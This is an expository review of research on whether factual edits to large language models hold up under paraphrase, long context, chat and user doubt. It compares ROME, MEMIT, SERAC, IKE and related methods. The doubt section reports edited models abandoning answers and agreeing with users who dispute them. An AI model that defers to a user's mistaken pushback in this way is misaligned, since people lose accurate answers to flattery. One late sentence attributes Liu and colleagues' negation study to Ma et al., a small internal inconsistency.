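# Ma et al. (2024) on the Robustness of Edits to Large Language Models

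## How a fact is edited and what counts as success

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes what a trained language model says about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and five coauthors (2024) asked whether such a change persists in ordinary use, where people reword their questions, chat at length and doubt the answers they get. They posted the first version on 8 February 2024 as *Is it Possible to Edit Large Language Models Robustly?* and presented the renamed paper that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

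Researchers in this field usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Misery, author, Stephen King). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object. One example in Ma et al. is "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins", which replaces the original answer, Stephen King, with a new answer, Dawkins. The edit is deliberately false because a model is very unlikely to have learned from its training text that Dawkins wrote the novel. If the model says so afterwards, the edit is almost certainly the cause. The direct prompt is the unfinished sentence "The author of Misery is", which is used both to make the edit and to test it.

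Changing only the reply to that one sentence would be of little use. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, defined the scope of an edit as the set of all inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. "Who wrote Misery?" is in scope, and so is "True or false: Stephen King wrote Misery", whose correct answer is now "false" although the question never mentions Dawkins. "Who wrote Carrie?" is out of scope and should still get Stephen King, however similar it looks. The boundary can be unclear, as Mitchell and colleagues concede. For example, the Dawkins edit does not determine whether the model should now describe Dawkins as a novelist.

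### ROME and MEMIT

Ma and colleagues compared six methods, including ROME and MEMIT, whose way of working explains much of how they fail. Both are locate-then-edit methods, which find the weights thought to hold a fact and change those weights directly.

A transformer, the kind of network behind these language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, which a stack of layers updates. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where facts enter this process. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6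 percentage points on average. Then they restored single internal states to their clean values. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward parts had a much larger peak effect than attention, 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix W of one such feed-forward part as a store of paired vectors. The input vector is called a key and the output vector a value, and training has set W so that multiplying it by a key k gives roughly the right value, Wk. In the example, the key stands for "Misery" and the value carries what the model has stored about Misery. An edit adds one new pair in three steps.

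1. The key, k∗. ROME runs the model on the subject's name behind 50 short random openings, reads off the vector that enters W at the subject's last token, and takes the average.
2. The value, v∗. Gradient descent searches for a vector that, in place of the layer's real output at that token, makes the model complete the direct prompt with the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions for "Misery is a" close to what they were. No weight changes yet.
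3. The weight change. ROME computes a new matrix W′ that sends k∗ exactly to v∗ and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible, in the least-squares sense.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in the store. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The difference v∗ − Wk∗ is the gap between the value the edit needs and the value the layer gives now. The old weights W are a least-squares fit from the keys K to the stored values V, so they satisfy WC = VKᵀ. Adding the condition W′k∗ = v∗ with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. The condition W′k∗ = v∗ then fixes Λ. The change is a column vector times a row vector,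 so it has rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

For a prompt with a different key k, the formula gives W′k = Wk + s(v∗ − Wk∗), where s = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗) is the share of the change that reaches that prompt. In an invented example where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, s is the dot product of the two keys. If k∗ is (1, 0) and a reworded prompt produces the key (0.6, 0.8), then s is 0.6 and the reworded prompt receives 60% of the change. A prompt with the key (0, 1) receives none. Whether 60% is enough to make the model answer "Richard Dawkins" depends on how strongly it favoured Stephen King before the edit.

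Overlaps can be lower in practice. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured them in LLaMA-2 on 100 examples, with the correction for C and scaled so that the original key scores 1.0. Rephrasing the subject, say from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally brought the overlap below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text gave overlaps between 0.2 and 0.9. The random openings in the first step are meant to guard against this kind of drift, but they are only 2 to 10 tokens long.

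These models process text from left to right, so the key depends only on the subject's name and the words before it. "Misery was written by" and "Misery is a novel by" therefore produce the same key at "Misery" and receive the same change there. The later layers may use that change differently in the two prompts, since ROME tuned v∗ on the direct prompt.

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the vector that the last of these layers should hold at the subject's last token for the new answer to come out. Working upwards, it then has each layer supply an equal part of the missing difference: the first layer a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains,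 and so on until the last layer closes it. After each step it recomputes the internal states, because a change low in the stack alters what the higher layers receive. Within a layer the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R the gaps between wanted and present values, and C₀ a weighted estimate of the same key statistics that ROME uses. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the difference neatly: ROME imposes the new fact as an exact constraint, whereas MEMIT minimises a squared error over old and new facts together. That compromise makes large batches possible. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT produced the new answer for 96.7% of the facts, and ROME, applied to one fact after another, for 21.0%. MEMIT's keys still come from the subject's last token, however, so its edits depend on overlap in the same way.

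### Other places to keep the new fact

KN, the method from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), stores the new fact in the weights attached to a few feed-forward neurons. It selects these neurons by estimating how much each one contributes to the right answer. In the model BERT, this gave about four neurons per fact.

MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), also changes the model's own weights. It uses small networks, trained in advance, to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted weight change.

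SERAC, introduced by Mitchell and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and stores the edit in an external memory. A classifier estimates whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a small second model answers instead of the main one.

In-context knowledge editing (IKE), as described in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), puts an editing prompt that states the new fact before the user's question and changes no weights.

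### Benchmarks and the usual measures

Most editing papers, including Ma and colleagues', use two sets of test facts, CounterFact and zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to go with ROME. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, and typically with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is still correct. zsRE is older and comes from question answering. Each of its records pairs a fact with a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues considered the unrelated fact a poor test for damage, since a bad edit is most likely to affect close neighbours.

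Both collections support the same three measures, though their names vary between papers. Efficacy, or reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the direct prompt. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, or specificity, is the share of out-of-scope questions whose answers the edit leaves unchanged. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0%, 96.4% and 75.4%. The unedited model scored only 78.1% on locality, so by these figures ROME had little room for improvement.

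A couple of paraphrases test only a small part of the editing scope. Definitions have since widened, and *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts questions whose answers follow logically from the edited fact as part of generality. The standard tests also lack negative cases. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English, then gave them the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still output "English", and all nine recent methods in the study failed on such negations. This is unsurprising for an editor built like ROME, because the word "not" comes after "Darrieux" and so the key is identical in both sentences.

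### How lenient scoring inflates success

Under CounterFact's original score, an edit succeeds when the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. If the new answer, "Richard Dawkins", gets 3% and the old answer, "Stephen King", gets 2%, the edit passes, even though the model will most likely write something else.

Many later papers score the words of the answer itself, but they give the model help that no user could provide. Under teacher forcing, the tester feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks only whether it predicts each next token. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model say that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Without this help, the model might begin with the wrong first name and never reach the right answer. Under teacher forcing, it receives "Horacio" regardless and only has to add "Coppola". If it does, a score that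 counts matching tokens gives it partial credit. Testers also commonly cut the output to the length of the correct answer. When asked about April Fools' Day, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Cut to length, this becomes "April 1st" and counts as fully correct.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids. They assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. The edited model was given the question with a task instruction and generated text freely until it stopped, and a second language model judged the answer. Six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

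That average mixes very unequal methods, one of which scored 1.2%. The figures for the locate-then-edit methods are more telling:

| Method, on Llama-2-7b-chat | Usual scoring, QAEdit | Free generation, QAEdit | Usual scoring, CounterFact | Free generation, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (a corrected variant) | 95.5% | 58.5% | 99.6% | 83.6% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 99.7% | 79.7% |

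Scores also fell on CounterFact, so QAEdit's harder questions are not the only cause of the drop. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8b, replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%. Letting answers run to their natural end, instead of cutting them to length, lowered it from 78.3% to 55.6%. Much of the inflation therefore came from hiding what the model wrote after the right answer, which was often repetition or a false addition. In such cases the edit did put the new answer into the output, but a user would also read the text that followed it.

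All these figures describe one edit at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in succession to the same model, average success under free generation fell to about 10%, and the rates for ROME and MEMIT fell to 0.2% or less. MEMIT is designed to edit many facts in one batch, and it does better when it receives all 1,000 that way. But when they tested different batch sizes on Llama-3-8b, the best score after 1,000 edits was still below 30%.

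Ma and colleagues had already scored freely generated text a year earlier, also with single edits in their main tests. Their accuracy is the share of outputs that contain the new answer, without teacher forcing or truncating the output to the answer's length. This measure is still somewhat lenient. They kept only the first sentence of each output, so it ignores any rambling afterwards, and it would count a sentence that names Dawkins only to reject him as correct. ROME reaches 99.9% on the direct prompt by this measure, so harsh scoring cannot explain the much lower accuracy they found when the wording changed.

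## What Ma and coauthors tested and found

### Fifty conversations with an edited model

Ma and colleagues first tested edits in chat, because they expected related facts to interfere with them. An edit that makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery* doesn't change the model's other information about him, such as his being a biologist. A conversation about his career can therefore lead to the edited fact through information the edit left unchanged. They hypothesised that every edited fact has at least one related fact like this.

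To test this, they used MEMIT to make 50 false edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2023. They made each edit in a separate run and used only edits that had worked. GPT-4 played the user, and the edited model answered as an ordinary chatbot. They told GPT-4 to take at most five rounds to check that the model gave the new answer, ask about things closely tied to the subject without naming the old or the new answer, and then return to the edited fact. In the example in the instructions, an edit turns the basketball player Jordan into a baseball player, and a good middle question is "Have you heard of the king of basketball?" Human annotators then read every conversation.

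In 19 of the 50 conversations (38%), the model gave the new answer, then later denied it and returned to the original. In another 11 (22%), it denied the new answer but settled on neither. The annotators found no confusion in 18 (36%), and Ma and colleagues do not explain the remaining two. Obvious hallucinations, meaning invented claims, appeared in 39 conversations (78%). One reply said that the United Kingdom borders China. In 8 conversations (16%), the model called something real fictional. For example, it said of a living American actress, "Ellie Kemper is a fictional character played by actress Elizabeth Banks". The paper reports that only 8% of conversations had neither confusion nor hallucinations. That must mean 4 of all 50, since 8% of the 18 unconfused conversations is not a whole number.

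The 19 reversions are the firmest of these results, because every one of those models had first given the new answer. Ma and colleagues did not run the same conversations with the unedited model, so it is unclear how many of the 39 hallucinations the edits caused. GPT-4 was meant to imitate a normal user, but it was instructed to act as a tester looking for confusion and to finish by asking whether Jordan was a basketball player or a baseball player. That question mentions the original answer, which may have prompted some of the reversions. On the other hand, Ma and colleagues point out that human questioners could be subtler than GPT-4 and do more damage.

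### One fact in sixteen settings

Because conversations are slow to produce and no two are alike, Ma and colleagues wrote fixed prompts for their main experiment and ran them on the first 2,000 test records of CounterFact and zsRE. One edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian, and its direct prompt is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is".

Three settings use a short prompt by itself. The first is the direct prompt. The second is an equivalent prompt from the benchmark, in this case an unrelated sentence about a building followed by "Dehkhoda Dictionary was written in". The third is a cloze, or fill-in-the-blank, prompt. A second language model, Vicuna-33B, expanded the direct prompt into a longer sentence, in which the dictionary "utilizes the __ language as its primary mode of communication". The edited model had to fill in the blank after seeing one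 solved example about a guitarist.

Twelve more settings put a longer text in front of the question. Ma and colleagues used four kinds:

- a related context, which is about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia article with the original answer removed;
- a noisy context, in which another article comes first, here one about a former president of the Philippines;
- a simulated dialogue of four or five turns about the dictionary;
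- a noisy dialogue, which also contains a stretch of unrelated chat about finding a cheap hotel with free parking.

Ma and coauthors followed each text with one of three questions: the direct prompt, the cloze, or the direct prompt with a pronoun in place of the subject ("The language of it is"). The last of the sixteen settings casts doubt on the new answer.

Ma and colleagues measured accuracy and also counted reversions, meaning outputs that contain the original answer. They ignored anything after phrases such as "instead of", so "Russian instead of Persian" would not count as a reversion. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the four methods that worked on the direct prompt.

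| CounterFact, Llama-2-7B-chat | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Equivalent prompt | 74.7 | 78.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Cloze | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
| Related context, direct prompt | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
| Related context, pronoun | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Doubt | 16.9 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 |

The other two methods often failed to produce the new answer. KN produced it for 2.3% of direct prompts. MEND did so for 55.6% of direct prompts, but only 9.6% of equivalent prompts.

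#### ROME and MEMIT

ROME scores 25 points lower on the equivalent prompt than on the direct one, but only 2.2% of its outputs on the equivalent prompt contain the original answer. Most of the failures contain neither the original answer nor the edited one. The prompts may be partly responsible, since "Dehkhoda Dictionary was written in" could just as well continue with a year or a city. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model has reverted to the original fact.

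With a related context, ROME's accuracy fell to 55.7% and reversion rose to 26.3%, although the passage no longer contained the original answer. When the question used a pronoun instead of the subject's name, the edited model gave the original answer (34.9%) more often than the new one (21.3%). This fits the way ROME works, because its change takes effect at the last token of the subject's name, which is missing from "The language of it is". The name does appear earlier in the passage, but the new fact has to reach the answer from there. MEMIT did better in both cases but still lost half its accuracy when the pronoun replaced the name.

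Text about the subject seems to cause most of the drop, and length alone probably does not explain it. Putting a second, unrelated article in front of the first lowered ROME's accuracy only from 55.7% to 51.7%. When Yan and colleagues added long random text instead of text about the subject, ROME's success fell by only 10.2%.

Ma and colleagues concluded from the reversions that an edit suppresses the original answer without erasing it. However, removing one word from a passage can leave other clues to the answer. The article on the Dehkhoda Dictionary still mentions Tehran University Press, and a reader who had never heard of the dictionary would guess Persian from that. Some reversions may therefore be inferences from the passage rather than recall of the original answer. A user who pastes an encyclopedia article into a chat sees the same result either way, but the reversions are less direct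 evidence of what the weights still store than the percentages suggest.

KN's edits almost never worked, so its outputs should resemble those of an unedited model and provide a rough comparison, unless the failed edits did damage. With a related context and the direct prompt, models edited with KN gave the original answer 50.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% for ROME and 14.5% for MEMIT. ROME's edits therefore still seem to prevent about half of the original answers in this setting. They prevent far fewer when the question contains a pronoun, where the rates are 34.9% for ROME and 43.3% for KN.

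CounterFact may also flatter these methods. On zsRE, with a noisy context and the direct prompt, ROME reached only 20.1% and MEMIT 33.5%.

#### SERAC and IKE

SERAC fails when its classifier misses a question, because the unedited model then answers it. This happened with clozes, where accuracy dropped from 100% to 1.4%. SERAC cuts long inputs from the left, so accuracy on them depended on whether the remaining text named the subject. Accuracy was 70.9% when the subject was named and 5.3% when the text had only a pronoun. With only a pronoun, 43.4% of outputs contained the original answer.

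IKE was the most robust method in nearly every setting. On CounterFact its lowest score outside the doubt test was 74.7%, though on zsRE it fell to 33.0% for clozes after a noisy context. IKE has an advantage over the other methods because each run involves a single edit, so the editing prompt always states exactly the fact that the question is about. A service with thousands of edits would first have to find the right one, a step this test omits. The measure can also be lenient. On clozes, 97.8% of IKE's outputs contained the new answer and 16.8% contained the original one, so at least one output in seven contained both and still counted as a success.

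### Does giving way to doubt show a weak edit?

Every method did badly in the doubt test, and even IKE, otherwise the best, fell to 1.3%. These results are the most striking in the paper and the most open to objection.

Both doubting prompts begin by giving the new answer, that the language of the dictionary is Russian. In the first, the user says this cannot be right, insists the answer is clearly "something else" and asks the model to rethink. In the second, the user says they are pretty sure it is Persian and asks "Am I right?" The second prompt also includes a prewritten reply from the model, "Yes! you are right. I apologize for any confusion." The model generates its own answer after this reply.

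The first prompt rules out the new answer, so a model that follows it has to give that answer up. The second supplies the original answer and has the model agree to it in advance. Some of ROME's 40.7% reversion under doubt may therefore be copying from the prompt, and such copying is not evidence of what the weights hold.

Ma and colleagues report only one combined figure for the two prompts, which doesn't show how much the written-in apology adds. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reuses both prompts but treats them as separate measures, and describes the one with the apology as the stronger.

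The lack of a control is a bigger gap. Ma and colleagues show one conversation in which the unedited model sticks to Stephen King as the author of Misery when the user doubts it, but they do not say how often this happens. If Llama-2-7B-chat gave up facts from its ordinary training four times out of five under the same prompts, ROME's 16.9% would mainly reflect the model's tendency to defer to users. If it gave them up only one time in ten, the same 16.9% would indicate a real weakness of edited facts. One could measure this by taking facts the unedited model knows and putting a false alternative in the second prompt.

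The limited evidence suggests that deference plays a large part. The methods in the table store the new fact in very different places (the weights, an external memory, the prompt), and none of them reached 25%. IKE doesn't change the weights, so an imperfect weight change can't explain its collapse. The user has simply added text that contradicts the editing prompt. Ma and colleagues also tested FT-M, a variant of plain fine-tuning, which scored 90.6% with a related context but only 7.1% under doubt.

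Edits held up much better against doubt in the 13-billion-parameter version of the model. ROME's accuracy rose from 16.9% to 44.8% and MEMIT's from 24.2% to 58.7%. Edits to the larger model were not more robust in every test, however. With a noisy context and the direct prompt, MEMIT scored 79.9% on the smaller model and 55.4% on the larger one. Ma and colleagues list the lack of larger models among their limitations. Results from two sizes of one 2023 model family give little basis for predicting whether edits to today's systems would be more or less robust.

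Apart from a supplementary run with 100 MEMIT edits, Ma and coauthors tested models with only a single edit. This made the tests lenient in one respect, because results can be much worse after many edits, as Yang and colleagues found with 1,000 successive edits.

### Well-known facts are harder to change

In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues tested which facts are hard to edit. They measured popularity in three ways. Frequency is the number of times people viewed the subject's Wikipedia article in a month. Connection is the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Co-occurrence is the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the object, which they used to estimate how readily one brings the other to mind.

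They then sorted CounterFact's facts by each measure and edited them with ROME and MEMIT. Popularity made little difference on direct prompts. On the benchmark's own paraphrases, ROME's accuracy for the most popular facts was below its average by about 14 points when popularity was measured by frequency, 21 by connection and 9 by co-occurrence. The gaps for MEMIT were 11, 13 and 7 points. The paraphrases are mild rewordings without any long context, so the experiment does not show how popular facts would do in the harder settings.

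This matters because the benchmarks contain few popular facts. Subjects in CounterFact and zsRE typically get hundreds or a few thousand page views a month, while tens of thousands are common for subjects in TriviaQA, a widely used set of quiz questions. A person chatting with a model is more likely to bring up popular subjects like those in TriviaQA.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the unedited model had learned the facts in the first place. Given CounterFact's direct prompts, Llama-2-7B-chat produced the original answer for only 31.8% of the facts. With a few solved examples and an instruction to answer briefly, it reached 57.0%. The improvement shows that much of the initial failure came from the prompt format, since an unfinished sentence can continue in many ways. For about 15% of CounterFact's facts and 36% of zsRE's, though, the model did not even assign the original answer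 a higher probability than the false one.

An edit to such a fact has little to overwrite and leaves the model little to revert to, so the reversion rates in the rewording test probably understate how often the model would revert on facts it has learned well.

The link between popularity and difficulty is a correlation, and its first step, from a fact's popularity to the model's ability to recall it, is weak. Within most types of relation, the rank correlation between the two was 0.1 to 0.3. Some types showed the opposite pattern. For example, the model rarely knew which cities are twinned, even when the cities were famous.

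A related worry is that nearly all the edits introduced false facts, whereas people who edit a model in practice mostly want to correct it. A true correction might fit better with the model's other facts and so last longer. Ma and colleagues give one example in which updating an outdated fact still led to confusion, and they ran further tests on MQuAKE-T, a set of facts that have changed over time. But their main figures all come from deliberately false edits.

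### Attempts at repair

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues tried four ways to make ROME more robust, using 1,000 CounterFact records. The first changes the edit by adding related passages, unrelated passages and dialogues of up to 100 tokens to the short random openings that ROME uses when it computes its key. The other three change only how the user's question is processed. In two of them, a model first identifies the fact the question is about and writes it as a short sentence, which the edited model then uses to help answer the question. The edited model itself does the first step in one version, and GLM-4, a separate language model, does it in the other. The fourth method applies the same step only to questions with a pronoun.

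| Accuracy (%) | Cloze | Related context | Related context, pronoun | Doubt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME unchanged | 67.0 | 55.6 | 21.0 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Longer texts when making the edit | 70.6 | 71.8 | 29.0 | 13.5 | 57.0 |
| Two steps, edited model only | 41.7 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| Two steps with GLM-4 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Pronoun questions only | 66.7 | 62.6 | 36.8 | 16.9 | 56.6 |

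The averages include the direct prompt, where every version scored about 100%. Computing the edit from longer texts helped with long texts but not with prompts that expressed doubt. The best average required a second model, GLM-4, which Ma and colleagues added because editing can damage a model's ability to reason. Relying on a second model loses much of the appeal of making a small change to one model's weights.

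The instructions for the first step may have contributed to the large gain under doubt. They contain three worked examples, which reduce a cloze, a dialogue and a doubting prompt to "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". The model therefore sees how to discard the same kinds of wording that the test uses, and the repairs might work less well on new kinds. More importantly, the two-step repairs turn a difficult question back into something close to the direct prompt, where ROME already worked. They do not make the edit itself more robust, and they would remove a user's objection even when the user had a good reason for it.

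## Whether an edit replaces the old fact or suppresses it

Ma and colleagues base their claim that the original answers are "not erased but suppressed" on two patterns. Reversions became more common as accuracy fell, and long passages about the subject triggered many of them. If the claim is right, an edited model still stores Stephen King as the author of *Misery*. If the edit had erased that fact, the model would be no more likely to answer King than any other novelist when the edit failed.

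ROME's formula suggests that the old fact should partly survive. For a reworded prompt whose key overlaps little with k∗, the edited layer produces nearly the same output as before. ROME also does not change the other layers, which may hold parts of the fact too. The formula does not show whether an edited model that reverts is recalling this stored fact.

### Other ways to arrive at the original answer

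A model could also copy the original answer from the prompt, or give it because the user insists. Neither explains ROME's 26.3% reversion with related contexts, because those passages did not contain the original answer and no user objected.

The doubt test is weaker evidence because copying and deference could both affect its results. IKE, which leaves the old fact in the weights, reverted in 49.3% of cases. ROME's similar rate of 40.7% does not by itself show that ROME also leaves the fact intact.

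The model may have guessed the old answer from clues in the passage, which is harder to rule out. For example, the article on the Persian dictionary mentions Tehran. One could test this by replacing the dictionary's name with an invented one throughout the passage. If the model still answered "Persian" about as often, the clues, rather than memory, would explain the reversions.

### Superficial editing

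Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied reversion using only facts that the unedited model had answered correctly. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the original answer when certain text precedes the prompt. For example, if an edit changes the model's answer for the U.S. president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the three prefixes they tried would be a summary of up to three sentences from Biden's Wikipedia article, Biden's name repeated several times, and the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

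The table shows how often the original answer came back in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on facts from CounterFact. AlphaEdit is a newer locate-then-edit method. With the plain prompt, all three methods made the new answer more probable than the original in every case.

| Reversion (%) | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
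| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These failure rates apply to cases selected for difficulty, not to edits in general. To build the test set, Xie and colleagues edited the known facts with ROME, tried the prefixes and kept only the cases in which the original answer returned. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results, so at least one of the three methods had already failed on each case. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the cases, which makes its 72.5% more striking, but it was still tested on these difficult ones.

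Copying is again a possible explanation, because two of the prefixes contain the original answer and a Wikipedia summary about the answer will nearly always name it. A control prefix with a third name would help test this. If repeating "Barack Obama" made the edited model answer "Obama" just as often, the reversions would only show that the model repeats names it has recently read.

Xie and colleagues then looked for where in the model the original answer returns. They ran the edited model on the plain prompt and replaced one internal state at a time with the matching state from a run with a prefix. Replacing early-layer states at the subject's last token made the new answer less probable, but it still ranked above the original. Replacing late-layer states at the prompt's last token pushed the original above the new answer. The prefix therefore seems to weaken the edit in early layers, which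 fits the way earlier text shifts ROME's key, while the original answer seems to return in late layers.

Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention part, do some of this late work. With ROME edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, switching off the most relevant heads lowered the original answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the original answer was still more likely. Since attention carries information from one token to another, these heads could be passing on a stored memory or copying the name from the prefix.

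That objection applies less to a smaller experiment by Xie and colleagues, who trained a model to forget information about chosen subjects, then searched automatically for strings of text that made it answer anyway. These strings need not name the answer, although the search optimised them to produce it. In the 50 cases they collected, a few attention heads in late layers were again active, and removing parts of their output cut the original answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%.

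### One mask that undoes many edits

Attempts to undo edits give more direct evidence. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited weight matrix. Each zero switches off one weight. They trained a single mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while switching off few weights and keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model. Then they applied it to 1,700 other edits. For MEMIT, they trained a mask on one batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on another.

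On these unseen edits, the masks made the original answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the editing method and the model. The masks switched off 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in a single layer.

The success on unseen facts matters because the same mask is used for every fact, so it cannot store the information that Stephen King wrote *Misery*. If the model answers "King" again, that information must still be somewhere in the model. However, the unseen facts belonged to the same ten relations as the training facts, so a mask might have learned which answers are common for a relation such as mother tongue. Holmov and colleagues checked this for ROME with ten new relations. The reversal rate fell only slightly in GPT-2 XL, from 82% to 77%. In Llama-3.2 it fell from 79% to 59%, so part of the effect there may depend on the relation.

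The measure needs more caution than the choice of relations. It only requires the original answer to be more probable than the new one, and the models had never firmly learned many of the original answers. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave them an average probability of 4.5%, and in Ma and colleagues' check it completed only 18.2% of CounterFact's direct prompts with the original answer. By a stricter measure, the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 60% to 78% of unseen edits. This is good evidence that masking can undo an edit, but where the unedited model's top prediction was wrong, undoing the edit does not restore a fact.

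Holmov and colleagues also traced how an edit hides the old answer by measuring how much each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit makes the edited layer contribute about 35 times as much as normal. The attention parts of later layers pick up this signal and pass it on, an effect they call overattention, while the later feed-forward parts behave much as before. In Llama-3.2, the surge comes later, mainly in layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removes the surge in both models.

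When they kept the mask in place while ROME was making new edits, editing success fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. ROME clearly depends on these weights, but more than a third of the edits still worked without them. They compared this only with ordinary ROME, so it is also unclear how much switching off the same number of random weights would reduce success.

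Holmov and colleagues needed the original answers and the unedited model to train their mask. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, used only the edited model. Their method splits the edited matrix into rank-one pieces and shrinks selected entries in the largest ones. Its target is the output of the same model with those pieces removed. They report that this moves chosen facts back towards their pre-edit answers and largely preserves the other edits, provided there are not too many. The procedure is not given the old answers, so they must come from what the edited model still stores.

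*The Anatomy of an Edit* offers similar evidence from a comparison with IKE. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while both attention and feed-forward parts suppressed the original. The pattern was similar for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE. IKE changes no weights, so this pattern can arise while the old fact remains intact.

Suppression is therefore much better supported than erasure for ROME and MEMIT. The reversal of unseen edits is stronger evidence for it than any of a model's outputs when its answers are questioned. Neither reversal study tested MEND or ordinary fine-tuning.

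### A shortcut from the subject to the new answer

Liu and colleagues explain fragile edits differently, by comparing editing with adversarial attacks. In one such attack, a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. An editing method also looks for a small change that forces a chosen output, so it may create a shortcut from "Danielle Darrieux" to "English" regardless of the words in between, including "mother language" and "not".

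To test this, Ma et al. made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100, with nine methods. They gave the edited models negated prompts, for which the new answer is wrong. They also showed the models the edited fact as a full statement and asked whether it was true or false. The table gives the range across the nine methods for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. High scores are good in the first and third columns and bad in the second.

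| Dataset | New answer, plain prompt (%) | New answer, negated prompt (%) | Calls the edited fact true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 46.1–76.5 |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 60.0–70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 16.3–34.2 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 45.8–65.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses under negation on every dataset. Their figures for Wiki-Counterfact contradict this, since the edited models gave the new answer to fewer than one in ten negated prompts. They also write that negation scores are usually higher on this dataset than on the others, but their table shows the reverse. The rates on this dataset were also low with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, between 2.2% and 14.8%, so the shortcut, whatever it is, does not always override the word "not".

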